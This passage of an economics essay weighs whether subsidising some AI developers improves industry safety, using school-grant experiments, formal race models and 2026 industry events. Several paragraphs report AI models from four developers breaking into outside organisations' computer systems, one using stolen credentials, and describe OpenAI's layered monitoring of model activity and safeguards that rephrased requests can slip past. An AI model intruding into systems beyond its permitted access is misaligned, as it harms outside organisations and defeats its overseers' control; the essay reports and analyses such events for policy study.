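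An evaluation confined to the schools that received grants would have missed almost half of the programme's benefit per dollar. The researchers measured cost-effectiveness as the average gain in test scores for every 100 dollars spent per pupil. The gain was 1.18 standard deviations for public schools alone. It rose by 85 per cent, to 2.18, when the researchers included private schools, whose pupils had also learned more at no extra cost to the government.

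Rivals do not always respond this way. In a VoxEU column, Andrabi and colleagues describe a programme to improve New York City's public schools that drew children out of private schools, some of which then closed. A very large school-building programme in the Dominican Republic also forced some private schools to close, although the survivors improved. They suggest that the size of the investment matters, because a private school can match a modest improvement and still make a profit, but may be unable to afford to match a large one.

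### Why the money spread in one case and not the other

A grant can improve schools that do not receive it only if the recipient improves and then threatens its rivals. When a private school was the only recipient, it grew but did not get better, so its rivals never faced a better competitor. The experiment therefore shows little about how private schools respond when a rival improves, but the public-school programme does show this because the public schools improved.

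Private school owners had a financial reason to use a grant to attract more children, while public schools had little. An extra pupil brings a private owner about 200 rupees a month, most of it profit if there is a spare desk. A public school in Punjab charges almost nothing, and its funding does not depend on enrolment.

The grants also differed in what they could buy. A single payment of 50,000 rupees is better suited to a lasting purchase, such as a desk, than to a salary that must still be paid after the money runs out. The public schools received larger sums over several years and were allowed to hire. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because in villages where every private school received a grant, each got the same single payment as a school that was the only recipient in its village, and these schools still raised teachers' pay.

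The threat to rivals was also greater in the public-school programme. A private school that adds places at the same fee and quality can fill them without taking many pupils from its neighbours. But a better public school gives parents an almost free alternative to nearby private schools, which depend on fees.

Two other differences make the comparison less certain. Andrabi and colleagues tested children about 16 months after the private grants, while the public-school programme had about four years to take effect, so their tests could have missed a slow response by unfunded rivals. Andrabi and colleagues also suggest that those rivals may have lacked the money to respond. A shortage of cash evidently did not always prevent a response, since the private schools that improved during the public-school programme had no grants either.

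The private-school experiment bears mainly on the third premise of the case for selective AI subsidies, that the money buys safety. If a subsidized developer spends the money on growth instead, its rivals have no safer competitor to match.

### What conditions add

*Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment across 350 public schools in Tanzania. Some schools received grants, others received bonuses for teachers based on pupils' results, and a third group received both. After two years, grants alone had not raised test scores, but grants combined with bonuses had raised them by more than the separate effects of the two added together.

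One reason may be that books and equipment help little unless teachers try to use them well. A school might even use new materials in place of teaching, so a grant alone could lower quality. Andrabi and colleagues caution that the Tanzanian estimate for grants alone is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Bonuses depend on a measured result, which teachers may find ways to raise without teaching better.

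A condition on what schools buy works differently from one on what pupils learn, and it can backfire. If schools can spend a grant only on things families would otherwise buy, such as textbooks, parents may buy less themselves. When schools in India and Zambia received small grants, families cut their own spending by almost as much, so the grants added almost nothing to total spending. The Punjab government didn't set such narrow rules for public schools and instead relied on the councils to choose and oversee the spending.

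Competition can sometimes substitute for conditions on a subsidy. Private schools in Punjab had no obligation to raise test scores, yet scores rose where every school received a grant. Andrabi and colleagues argue that funding all the competitors could reduce the need to supervise schools or tie grants to test scores. A lone recipient faces less competitive pressure, so conditions matter more when only some competitors are subsidized.

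None of these three experiments tested a grant that went to a lone private school and depended on its quality, which would have been the closest match to a selective conditional subsidy. The Tanzanian result suggests that such a condition could supply the incentive that lone recipients in Punjab lacked. But the bonuses in Tanzania went to teachers in public schools, whereas a private owner in Punjab would have had to give up a profitable expansion to improve quality instead.

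## Why competing AI developers may spend too little on safety

In Ghandour and Straume's model, private schools offer too little quality because a better school would provoke its rival into cutting fees. An AI developer could spend too little on safety even without that motive, because some of the damage from its systems falls on outsiders, the first company to build a very capable system may take most of the profit, and rivals can copy safety methods for free. Each of these causes can operate without the others. For example, a monopolist would have no one to race against, but its systems could still harm outsiders.

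### Harm to outsiders

In 2026, models from four leading AI developers broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. Google and Meta disclosed that their models had made similar intrusions during security tests.

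A developer bears part of the cost of such accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has good reason to avoid that expense in future, but less reason to consider the time that Hugging Face's staff lost, unless Hugging Face can make OpenAI pay for it.

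Even a perfect court could not close this gap for very large losses, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. By that standard, an AI accident with the same death toll would cost about $13 trillion. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in early 2026 (The Irish Times, *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026).

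A company of that size could lose at most 4 per cent of the 13 trillion. A precaution that only made this catastrophe less likely would have to prevent 260 million dollars of expected harm for every 10 million it cost before the company gained from it. A company worth ten times as much would still ignore more than 60 per cent of the loss.

### The race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began the formal study of AI races with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team decides how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. The less careful the winner was, the more likely a disaster is. Disaster can also become more likely when more teams compete or when teams know how far their rivals have got.

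Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed stock of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, each firm expects to be worse off, rather than better off, when somebody achieves AGI, but races anyway.

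A smaller race, with invented rules and figures, shows how this can happen. Identical firms share a fixed stock of resources equally. The first to reach AGI earns 100 billion dollars if its system is safe. A catastrophe costs every firm 100 billion dollars, whichever firm causes it. If the winner puts a share *x* of its resources into speed, the chance of catastrophe is *x*/2. AGI takes two and a half years on average if every firm puts all its resources into speed, and proportionally longer if they put in less. Firms discount future gains and losses at 5 per cent a year.

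In equilibrium, each firm chooses

*x* = (1 − *u*)/2

where *u* is what the firm expects to gain from the whole race, in today's money and in units of 100 billion dollars. A firm with more to gain from the race takes more care over how it ends.

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Average wait for AGI (years) | Chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected gain when AGI arrives (billion dollars) | Chance of catastrophe if every firm had twice the resources |
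|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 | 12.5% | 75 | 9.8% |
| 2 | 43% | 5.8 | 21.6% | 18 | 21.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 5 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 55% | 4.5 | 27.7% | −13 | 28.1% |

The critical number of firms here is three. As rivals enter, a firm's chance of winning the prize shrinks, but its loss from a catastrophe stays the same. With five firms, each would prefer that AGI never arrive. But a firm that dropped out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, and its expected loss would grow from $11 billion to $22 billion in today's money.

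The risk of a shared catastrophe does little to slow developers down. If Alder overtakes an equally careful Birch, Alder's chance of winning the prize rises and its risk of catastrophe stays the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model of the race, where a catastrophe that hits all the racers cancels out of the conditions that determine when they move.

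The firms in the invented race spend too little on safety even by their own standards. If all three firms in the third row bound themselves to putting only 15 per cent of their resources into speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 25 to 8 per cent, and each firm's expected gain would rise from zero to 13 billion dollars. But if the other two kept to 15 per cent, any one firm could raise its expected gain to 20 billion by returning to 40 per cent. This part of the shortfall would exist even if nobody outside the industry stood to lose anything.

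Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but lowers the chance of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more (last column of the table). In the invented race, when firms expect to gain from AGI, extra resources bring the gain sooner, which raises *u* and leads firms to put a smaller share into speed. When firms expect to lose, extra resources bring the loss sooner, which lowers *u* and leads them to put a larger share into speed. Unconditional support could therefore make a race between two developers slightly safer and a race between five slightly more dangerous.

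Dziuda, one of the paper's three authors, told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that the best approach may be to limit the number of competitors and support the rest. The authors also see a case for a publicly backed developer that puts safety ahead of speed, because its caution could encourage private firms to be more careful. But they find that such a developer improves welfare only in some environments, since it also adds a competitor.

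These results depend on how much more the winner earns than the runner-up. In the invented race the runner-up earns nothing, but several AI developers already sell competing models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If coming second by a few months still pays well, developers have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Nobody knows whether it would still pay well if the race were to build a system that could speed up AI research.

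There is little direct evidence that rivalry takes resources away from safety. The Irish Times reported in February 2026 that, according to ten current and former employees, OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to ChatGPT while under pressure from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. The dispute was about research in general, so even the employees' account does not show that safety work suffered.

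### Safety knowledge that rivals can copy

Suppose that a technique for stopping models from helping hackers would cost 30 million dollars to develop and would save the AI companies Alder, Birch and Cedar 20 million each. Together they would gain 60 million, twice the cost. But if one company develops the technique and the others copy it, the company that paid for it loses 10 million. Each would therefore rather wait for another to develop it, even if their models never harmed outsiders and none of them cared about being first.

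The prospect of being copied by rivals can discourage only some kinds of safety spending. When a company hires guards for its data centre, they don't protect its rivals' data centres. If it monitors its models during training, rivals can copy the method, but they still pay for the computing power each time they use it. The resulting underinvestment should therefore be largest in research and smaller in day-to-day precautions.

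A developer may also want rivals to copy it. If an accident at Birch would make the public angry at the whole industry, Alder is better off when Birch uses Alder's technique. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic's strategy from the start included publishing safety methods so that other companies could adopt them. Publishing spreads the knowledge a company produces but does not give the company a share of what that knowledge is worth to others, so the company may still produce too little.

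### When competition raises safety spending

Tsoy shows that competition can also increase spending on safety against everyday errors, such as bad advice or offensive language. In the model, several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, use one supplier's language model. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to pay for safety.

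The supplier first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. Next, the agencies decide how much training to add for their own purposes, and finally they compete for customers. The supplier's training helps every agency, but the training an agency adds helps only that agency.

An agency's costs include a term *b*/*N*^*β*, where *N* is the amount of useful safety training behind its chatbot, *b* is how much accidents matter to costs, and *β* is how quickly training reduces them. If each unit of training costs *λ*, the agency wants a total of

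*N* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

where *A* measures how much the agency's profit rises when its costs fall. The supplier's training counts towards this total, and the agency pays for the rest.

An agency with lower costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they are largely a transfer. Agencies therefore buy more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. They also exceed the level that is best for the market, counting both profits and consumers' gains from the product, whenever

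*γ*²(*m* − 1) + *γ* > 2

Here *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how readily customers switch between them. With *γ* = 0.8 and three agencies, the left side is 0.64 × 2 + 0.8 = 2.08, which just meets the condition. If we leave out a common factor, *A* is 4.67 for an agency that considers only its own profit, 4.6 for the market as a whole and 2 for the industry's total profit.

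The table keeps *γ* at 0.8 and sets *β* to 1, so doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents. It assumes the agencies still do some training of their own.

| Agencies | *γ*²(*m* − 1) + *γ* | Safety training compared with the best level for the market | Safety training per agency (two agencies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 6% below | 100 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 0.7% above | 92 |
| 10 | 6.56 | 17% above | 62 |

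In this model, ten agencies overspend on safety by more than three do, even though each agency's chatbot is less safe. More competition cuts each agency's profits and sales, so each has less to gain from safety. Overspending is measured against the best level of safety for the market, which falls even faster than the level the agencies choose.

The benchmark is also too low for judging what is best for society, because it leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. With three agencies, the excess over the benchmark is so small that counting even a little of that harm would turn it into a shortfall, though with ten agencies more of the harm would have to be counted. The model excludes catastrophic risks altogether.

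The supplier has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Tsoy assumes that accidents do not directly damage the supplier's reputation or make it liable, so it gains from safety only through the fees it can charge. If it has the same bargaining power as each agency and charges a flat subscription, it receives half of the extra value its safety training creates. If it charges by the amount of text processed, it receives only 39 per cent in the example with three agencies. As long as the agencies still do some safety training, the supplier does too little. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay it to do more, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for a benefit the others would share.

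A subsidy to the supplier can still leave the final products no safer. Suppose that each agency wants 100 units of training, of which the supplier provides 60 and the agency adds 40. If a subsidy leads the supplier to provide 80, each agency adds only 20, and the chatbots are as safe as before. The subsidy may save money, since the supplier does once what each agency was doing separately. To make the chatbots safer in this case, the government would have to subsidise the agencies. If it paid a quarter of their training costs, they would aim for about 115 units.

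The advice reverses when the supplier already provides more than the agencies want. The agencies then add nothing, and only a subsidy to the supplier raises safety. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies involved, since they gain from the supplier's extra work.

Tsoy's conclusions conflict less with those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues than they appear to, because the two models describe different kinds of competition. Tsoy models competition among businesses that use AI and pay for their own chatbots' mistakes. There is only one supplier, so there is no race to build the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model competition among the companies that build AI, which risk causing a catastrophe that would harm everyone. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic faces both situations. Business customers may press it to reduce everyday errors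 while its race with other developers leads it to neglect rarer and larger dangers.

### How much spending would be enough

Jones estimates how much society should spend on reducing the chance that AI causes human extinction. He imagines a person who divides income between consumption and safety. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *effectiveness* × *risk* × *value of life*

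Jones starts with a cautious guess of 0.01 for effectiveness, which is the percentage fall in the risk when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. He takes the risk to be 1 per cent over the next two decades. The value of life is put at 10 million dollars, about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 gives 1.8 per cent of income.

That is a rough lower bound. Jones's full model gives 15.8 per cent of national income every year. It assumes that the danger comes after ten years, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part. Halving the risk to 0.5 per cent lowers the figure to 8.3 per cent. If only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, it falls to 5.9 per cent. None of these figures includes any weight for future generations.

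Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of national income. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations, but zero in 33 per cent, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent. In the survey he cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

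One per cent of American national income is roughly 290 billion dollars a year, more than half of what OpenAI was worth in early 2026. No plausible safety budget at a developer comes near that. However, Jones's figure covers all of society's spending on the problem, including government research and defences against misuse. The result also depends heavily on how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes, which nobody has measured. Jones concludes that society is very likely underinvesting. His model supports that conclusion if safety spending works at least moderately well, but it cannot show how much of the shortfall developers should make up.

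### What developers spend

Developers' published figures mostly describe changes in safety work, not its total cost. The best-known is OpenAI's figure for stronger monitoring, which would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI announced the monitoring, along with stronger security, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities.

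OpenAI's monitoring uses detectors that need little computing power to scan a model's activity, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems for a closer look. It covers certain kinds of training and testing for the more capable models, and all use of Astra. Monitoring adds a fifth to the computing power this work uses, so if the work took up 30 of every 100 units of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add 6 more. Some readers took the figure to mean that OpenAI was devoting a fifth of its resources to safety, but Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that it is not a share of the company's chips, budget or researchers.

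OpenAI also gave up time, which is a form of safety investment. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) recorded a 77 per cent rise between January and September in the weeks of work its researchers spent on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face break-in. The percentage does not show how much safety work OpenAI was doing in January.

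In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next leading model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Even at 2 million dollars a year each, 100 employees would cost 200 million dollars a year, while 1 per cent of national income is 290 billion, more than a thousand times as much. The delay may well have cost Anthropic more than the staff did.

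These steps show that developers will sometimes give up speed without a legal requirement, but not that they now spend enough on safety. OpenAI's safety work was already growing before the Hugging Face break-in, but the pause and the faster growth came after that expensive and embarrassing accident. This fits the theory, which predicts that a company will respond to losses it bears itself. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but that the incident had made them more urgent. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

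The reactions to OpenAI's pause fit the idea of a race fairly well. Nick Moës, head of the think tank The Future Society, argued in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that Anthropic could replace OpenAI if OpenAI kept slowing down while others did not. Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a company may support industry-wide rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

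### Reputation and customers

The main argument against expecting a large shortfall is that safety helps a developer compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but says Anthropic aims to make companies compete on safety. In his November essay, he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

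The mechanism is plausible and could matter a great deal in a business that depends on a few highly skilled people. Employees may also care about harm to strangers, which customers have less reason to pay to prevent. A travel agency, for example, wants a chatbot that gives correct advice, but it gains little from a safeguard that stops somebody else from using the same model to design a weapon.

The evidence for it is weak. It consists mainly of recollections by Amodei, who heads a company that benefits from a reputation for safety, and he does not compare practices that recruits mentioned with practices they did not. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of the practice's importance. Even if rivals do adopt a practice, they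 may choose one that is cheap or easy to advertise.

Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy can backfire, because a company that stays at the front of the field has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. In the hypothetical race, a firm that inspired its rivals to spend a little more on safety could still increase the danger if it also made them work faster.

Better evidence would come from cases where customers or employees could see that one developer had become safer and researchers could measure what its rivals then did. OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's delay in November look like such a case, but both companies were also learning that their models had become more dangerous, which alone could explain both slowdowns.

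## How AI safety differs from the quality of a public service

In Ghandour and Straume's school model, funding one private school is enough because it removes the only cause of low quality, the competition externality. AI developers have other reasons to spend too little on safety, so one subsidy could achieve more or less depending on how closely AI safety resembles school quality.

### Whether buyers notice safety

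A regulated price per customer, like the price per pupil in the school model, would encourage an AI developer to improve only the kinds of safety that customers can see and want.

Business customers do look for some kinds of safety. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026. Fifty-five per cent of organisations named reliability, including managing false statements by models, as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53 per cent named privacy and security.

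Consumers care about privacy but often don't know how much of it a product gives them. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. More than 80 per cent worried about how companies use their conversations, yet about 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant's developer trains models on those conversations. When choosing between hypothetical subscriptions, respondents were willing to pay about $11 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations and $3 a month to keep the conversations out of training. A developer earns little of that money if customers don't know its policy.

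Trust alone does not determine which assistant people use, either. Among respondents who ranked both, 59 per cent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent of all users and Claude for 7 per cent. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76 per cent of its users and 41 per cent of those who knew of it but did not use it. Zou cannot tell whether using Claude leads people to trust it or people who already trust it choose it. If use leads to trust, many customers judge an assistant's safety only after they have chosen it, much as parents discover a teacher's enthusiasm after enrolling a child.

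Customers may even dislike a safeguard. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model could mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic, which had faced complaints that its models refused too many legitimate requests, promised 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Fewer interventions need not mean less safety, since a more accurate filter also intervenes less often. But a stricter filter can make the product worse for the customer, whereas in the school model every family prefers higher quality.

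### Benefits to people outside the market

Ghandour and Straume assume that a school's quality benefits only its own pupils, whereas a safeguard that stops an AI model from helping to build a weapon mostly protects people who have never used it.

The school example can include such outsiders. The figures below come from extending Ghandour and Straume's model and are not among their results.

Suppose that each school's quality *q* is also worth (*h*/3)*q* to people outside the market. This benefit does not depend on the school's share of pupils, because an AI developer with few customers may be able to cause as much harm as one with many. Everything else stays the same, with *β* = 3, *k* = 5 and a third of the million pupils at each of City School, Harbour and Meadow.

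A planner would now count both groups and set *β*/3 + *h*/3 = *kq*, so the first-best quality is

*q* = (*β* + *h*)/(3*k*)

When *h* = 3, outsiders gain as much as families do, and the first-best quality rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Meadow, the unfunded private school, earns nothing from outsiders, so it still sets *β*/3 = *kq* and chooses 0.2.

| Benefit to outsiders | First-best quality | Meadow's quality, only City School funded | Meadow's quality, Harbour funded too |
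|---|---|---|---|
| None (*h* = 0) | 0.2 | 0.187 | 0.2 |
| Equal to families' benefit (*h* = 3) | 0.4 | 0.187 | 0.2 |
| Ten times families' benefit (*h* = 30) | 2.2 | 0.187 | 0.2 |

Funding Harbour removes the competition externality but does not address the harm Meadow causes to third parties. When *h* = 3, the funding closes only a sixteenth of the gap between Meadow's quality and the first-best level. That improvement is worth about 14 million dollars a year, and the remaining shortfall costs society another 100 million.

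Third-party harm is a reason to include every provider in the scheme. The regulator can bring Harbour up to 0.4 by raising its price from 2,143 to 3,286 dollars per pupil, but it can't do the same with Meadow, whose income comes only from families. Meadow would choose 0.4 only if it had two thirds of all pupils. If the regulator included Meadow too, a price of 3,000 dollars would lead both private schools to choose 0.4.

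The price needed also depends on how much customers value quality. If families valued it a tenth as much and outsiders valued it the same as before, the first-best quality would be 0.22, and Harbour would need about 13,600 dollars per pupil to reach it. If families did not value quality at all, no price per pupil would work, and the payment would have to depend on quality itself, which somebody would have to verify.

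### When one failure harms everyone

In the extended school example, an improvement at Harbour benefits outsiders by the same amount however bad Meadow is. But when any developer could cause a catastrophe, making one developer safer benefits outsiders less if the others are more dangerous. In the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe, so society is safe only if all of them avoid it.

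Suppose that three AI companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each independently avoid disaster with probability 0.9. The probability that all three do so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If a subsidy raises Alder's probability to 0.99, the joint probability rises only to about 0.802. Alder is now ten times less likely to cause a disaster, but the overall chance of one has fallen by only about a quarter, from 27 to 20 per cent. Making Alder perfectly safe would raise the joint probability to just 0.81, whereas bringing all three companies to 0.99 would raise it to 0.97.

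If Birch's and Cedar's probabilities of avoiding disaster each fell only slightly, from 0.9 to below about 0.858, society would be in more danger than before the subsidy. Alder's improvement also adds less to joint safety when its rivals are less safe. If Birch and Cedar each avoided disaster with probability 0.5, the improvement would add only about 0.02.

Deliberate misuse can be worse still, because a criminal can choose which model to attack. If the criminal knows which model has the weakest safeguards and attacks that one, strengthening Alder's model achieves nothing while Birch's and Cedar's models stay the same.

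In the other case that Jensen and colleagues consider, only the winner of a race can cause a disaster, and one payment can raise the overall probability of safety much more. If the three companies are equally likely to win, raising Alder's probability of being safe from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the overall probability from 0.9 to 0.93. If Alder has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the overall probability rises to 0.972.

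Which case is more realistic depends on the harm. In 2026, models from four developers broke into outside computer systems, so a developer's models can cause harm on that scale without the developer winning a race. A disaster that only the most advanced system could cause would fit the winner-only case better, at least until other developers caught up.

### Speed and the prize for being first

Harbour can pay for a new laboratory without falling behind Meadow in anything else. An AI developer may have to give up speed or capability. Jensen and colleagues represent this safety-performance tradeoff by writing a developer's odds of avoiding disaster as

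*s* = *A* × *X*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

where *X* is the computing power spent on safety, *p* is the system's performance, *A* measures how productive safety work is, *α* is how quickly extra computing power improves safety, and *θ* is the strength of the tradeoff. With *θ* = 1, doubling performance halves the odds. A developer that started at odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9, would drop to 4.5 to 1, or about 0.82. If *α* is 0.5, it would need four times as much computing power for safety to get back to where it started.

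The tradeoff may be weak or even reversed for some products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe. Tsoy assumes that additional safety training does not make a model less useful, which is reasonable for mistakes such as offensive language or unqualified advice. Other safeguards are more likely to have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that stronger safeguards may reduce a system's performance or usefulness, and that filters on a model's inputs and outputs need extra computing power.

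The school model also has no prize for finishing first. Gan models three developers who compete for such a prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In this model, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by 2.5. Each developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by 33 times the amount that would justify the delay for all three together. About 90 per cent of that threshold comes from the contest for the prize, and changing a rival's product prices would not remove that contest.

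Gan calculates that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent if one developer slowed to the pace that is best for all three, and to 6 per cent if all three did. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers spend half their computing power on making systems more capable. The contest's large role is therefore partly a result of these assumptions. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe instead, the contest accounts for less of the difference between racing and a common rule.

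Commercial leads in AI have been short-lived. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies. The most popular model usually lost its lead within months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025.

However, OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so its figures may understate the value of a lead elsewhere. Most firms that used several models still gave more than 90 per cent of their usage to one. A lead that fades within months gives developers only a modest reason to neglect safety.

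### Prices, demand and the public provider

Funding Harbour helps Meadow only because the regulator also fixes Harbour's price. A grant or tax credit to Alder would leave it free to set its own prices. Birch could still hold down the quality that customers notice to encourage Alder to charge more, so the competition externality that the subsidy was meant to remove would remain.

That externality could well exist among AI developers, because a developer may spend months training a model whose price it can change overnight. However, a regulator would struggle to set the right price. OECD's *Developments in artificial intelligence markets* (2025) estimates that AI prices, adjusted for quality, fell by an average of 80 per cent in two years. If prices fell at a steady rate, a price that was right in January would be about 50 per cent too high by July.

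The products change quickly too. The OECD found that newer models displaced an average of 30 per cent of frontier models every month. Demirer and colleagues explain that developers also charge different rates for the text a customer sends, the text a model produces, its intermediate reasoning and text it has already processed. A regulator would have to set all these rates for each new model, as well as the share that customers pay.

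Total demand is fixed in the school model but can grow in the AI market. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some new LLMs mainly attracted new users, while others took users from competing LLMs. A subsidised developer could therefore grow without putting much pressure on its rivals, as the lone grant recipients in Punjab did when they added desks.

Growth in use can also cancel out a safety improvement. If a subsidy halves accidents per task but doubles the number of tasks, total accidents stay the same.

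The AI market also has no public provider like City School. Companies run all eight assistants in Zou's survey, and none of these companies aims solely to maximise social welfare. Ghandour and Straume's result can hold without a public provider, but more private providers then need funding, because the result requires that no two unfunded providers compete directly. If City School were an ordinary private school, the regulator would have to fund two of the three schools.

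The number could be larger still for AI, because an AI developer may compete with many others at once, while each provider on Ghandour and Straume's circle competes only with its two neighbours. If every developer competed directly with every other, the regulator would have to fund all but one. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 organisations with models on the market in December 2025. Many of them serve different uses and hardly compete, but several large developers sell to the same customers. A publicly backed developer that put safety first could play City School's role, though it would also add a competitor to the race.

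### Which kinds of safety resemble service quality

The comparison with schools works better for some kinds of AI safety than for others.

| Kind of safety | Who mainly benefits | Can customers check it before buying? | Can one developer's failure harm everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Customers | Largely, by trying the product | Rarely |
| Privacy | Customers and the people whose data they hold | Partly, through contracts and audits | Rarely |
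| Preventing misuse | Outsiders | Only with difficulty | Yes |
| Keeping control of AI systems | Everyone | Hardly at all | Yes |

Reliability is the aspect of AI safety most similar to the quality of a public service. A bank can test a model on its own documents before buying, and it loses money if the model makes mistakes, so it will pay more for a reliable model. One developer's errors also do not usually make another's product worse. Even for reliability, the government would have to regulate prices to reproduce the school result.

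The need for a subsidy is also less clear here, because customers already reward reliability. However, the supplier in Tsoy's model may still provide too little of it.

Privacy fits the comparison slightly less well. A hospital can bar a developer by contract from training models on its records, but checking that the developer complies is harder. Some of the benefit also goes to patients, who did not choose the model.

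Misuse fits the comparison with public service quality poorly because the customer may be the source of the danger. A person who wants help with a cyberattack prefers a model with weak safeguards, and the victims have no say in the purchase. Buyers also cannot easily judge how well a safeguard works, since a model that refuses a direct request may comply when somebody rephrases it or breaks it into smaller steps.

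Of the AI risks, loss of control least resembles poor quality in a public service. Customers bear only a small part of the harm, and a developer could cause a disaster with a model it had never sold. Gan separates the risk of using a capable model from the risk of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A regulated price per customer would give the developer no direct reason to take more care during training.

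## Which developers to pay, and how rivals respond

The second premise of the case for selective subsidies is that paying some developers lowers total risk even after their rivals respond. Jensen and colleagues tested this most directly, in a model where a government can cut the price of computing power for one developer while the others pay full price. They found that a very large subsidy makes disaster unlikely, but a modest one can make it more likely, even if it goes to a developer that worries more about safety than its rivals do.

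### The race in the model

Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it puts an amount *X*ₚ into performance, its system reaches a performance of

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

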